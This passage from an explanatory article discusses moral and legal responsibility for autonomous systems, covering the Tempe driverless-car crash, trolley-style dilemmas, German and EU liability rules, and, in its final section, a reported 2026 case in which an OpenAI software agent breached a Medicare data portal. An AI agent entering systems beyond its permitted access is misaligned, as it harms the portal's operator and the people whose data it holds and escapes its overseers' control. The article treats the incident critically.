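Some philosophers accept Matthias's conclusion. Richter, citing Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, calls this response "fatalism", the view that learning systems cannot be culpable, so a society that introduces them has to give up on culpability. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow instead argued that armies should not use autonomous weapons if nobody can fairly answer for the deaths they cause.

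The most common reply is that responsibility stays with developers and operators. In *Verantwortungsvoller Einsatz von KI?*, Ammon, Dössel and colleagues (2021) report that a working group at the Berlin-Brandenburg Academy of Sciences found the debate over whether AI itself could be responsible to be a dead end. Its members agreed that responsibility presupposes a rational subject, and they thought it more important to identify the responsible developers and users than to refine the concept. They recommend training users and making systems whose results people can follow. An expert statement for the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, supports the same division between people and machines, comparing the intentions we think we see in machines to phantoms in the clouds.

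The Tempe crash supports looking for responsible people, as the working group does. It also suggests that competence isn't enough, because knowing how to brake doesn't keep a person alert through hours in which nothing happens. The working group's reply also doesn't cover harm that occurs even though everyone took proper care. We blame nobody when an earthquake destroys a house that met every building regulation. Unlike an earthquake, a company that runs driverless cars chose to create the risk and profits from it. That is a good reason to make the company pay compensation, though only a weak one for calling it guilty.

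Several parties can also share responsibility. In the University of Oldenburg's *Wenn Maschinen entscheiden*, an interviewee points out that a car's driving decisions also rely on cloud maps and data from other vehicles. If the car in front sends false data, or someone has tampered with the maps, the manufacturer is only one of several parties that might be responsible. Shared responsibility suits such cases, as well as the NTSB's list of causes. It works badly when each contribution was small and excusable, because several blameless acts don't add up to blame. It also allows each party to blame the others.

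A third possibility is to decide before the first journey who will answer for harm, such as the owner or an insurer. Victims can then be compensated even for a failure nobody could foresee. But being chosen does not make someone blameworthy, and the arrangement is unjust if that person has no real power over the machine. Uber had, in effect, decided in advance that Vasquez would be the final safeguard if the system failed.

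### Why the crash was not a dilemma

Much of the debate about self-driving cars concerns a different kind of case, in which a car must hit one person or another. This case derives from the trolley problem, a thought experiment about diverting a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of five. Schäffner considers such dilemmas central to the ethics of autonomous driving. She describes them as conflicts between individuals' legitimate interests that have no clear solution but that someone must still decide.

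There was no such conflict in Tempe, because braking earlier would have saved Herzberg without sacrificing anyone else. Even a perfect rule for dilemmas would have made no difference, since the software had not recognised that a person was crossing the road.

In June 2017, an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry published twenty rules for automated driving. It held that genuine dilemmas between one life and another depend on the actual situation, so programmers cannot settle them in advance in a way that is ethically beyond question. Under its rules, a system facing an unavoidable accident must not choose victims by personal features such as age or sex. The commission also ruled out weighing victims against each other, although it thought general programming to reduce the number of injuries could be justifiable.

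Under another of its rules, which is more relevant to the Tempe crash, manufacturers should design vehicles so that critical situations do not arise. This mostly depends on how much risk a car imposes on different people in ordinary traffic. *Ethical decisions of autonomous vehicles*, an article from bidt, a Bavarian institute for digital research, draws on works including an algorithm by Maximilian Geisslinger and colleagues (2023) that plans a car's path by weighing the risks to all road users. Uber's one-second delay also distributed risk, although nobody had to describe it as an ethical decision.

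### The law in December 2026

Germany has allowed driverless cars in approved operating areas since 2021. Its Road Traffic Act requires each car to have a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch it off remotely and approve manoeuvres it proposes. The supervisor does not have to watch the road continuously. If the car cannot handle a situation, it must stop safely on its own. This is better than Uber's arrangement, which relied on a bored person to notice a hazard within seconds. The Act also adopts the commission's ban on weighing lives by personal features.

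The registered keeper of the car is liable for injuries even if not at fault, up to 10 million euros when the car was driving itself. This assigns responsibility in advance, and compulsory insurance makes it likely that victims will receive the money.

The EU has also revised its rules on defective products. The new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 rules still govern older ones. The new directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Injured people must still prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but courts can order companies to disclose evidence and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale when they judge whether it is defective.

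Manufacturers can still generally escape liability if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though member states may restrict this defence. The defence creates something like Matthias's gap in law, because the victim of an unforeseeable failure may have to bear the loss.

The directive doesn't help people whose claim rests on someone's fault rather than on a defective product. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have let courts presume a link between a defendant's fault and an AI system's output in such claims. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. These claimants must therefore rely on national law.

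### A software agent in a Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks on computers by itself, breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026). Nobody told the government until September, according to the article. It also reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

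Holding the developer responsible still makes sense here. It was possible to know that an agent with access to outside systems might enter one it should leave alone, even without foreseeing this particular portal. Knowing whose agent it was is enough to assign responsibility without solving Rosengrün's puzzle about which copy of a program is the original. The delay in telling the government also raises the question of which people knew of the breach and when.

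Sharing responsibility is harder to justify. The portal's operator may have had weak security, but it had not agreed to take part in anything, just as Herzberg had not agreed to take part in a road test.

Assigning responsibility in advance works least well for software agents, because the German model depends on things they usually lack. A driverless car has a registered keeper, compulsory insurance and an approved driving area. An agent can reach a computer in another country within seconds, and its user may not notice. The EU's new product rules would not solve this problem even if they applied in Australia. They cover injury, property damage and the loss of private data, but people cannot claim for a breach of privacy alone or for discrimination.
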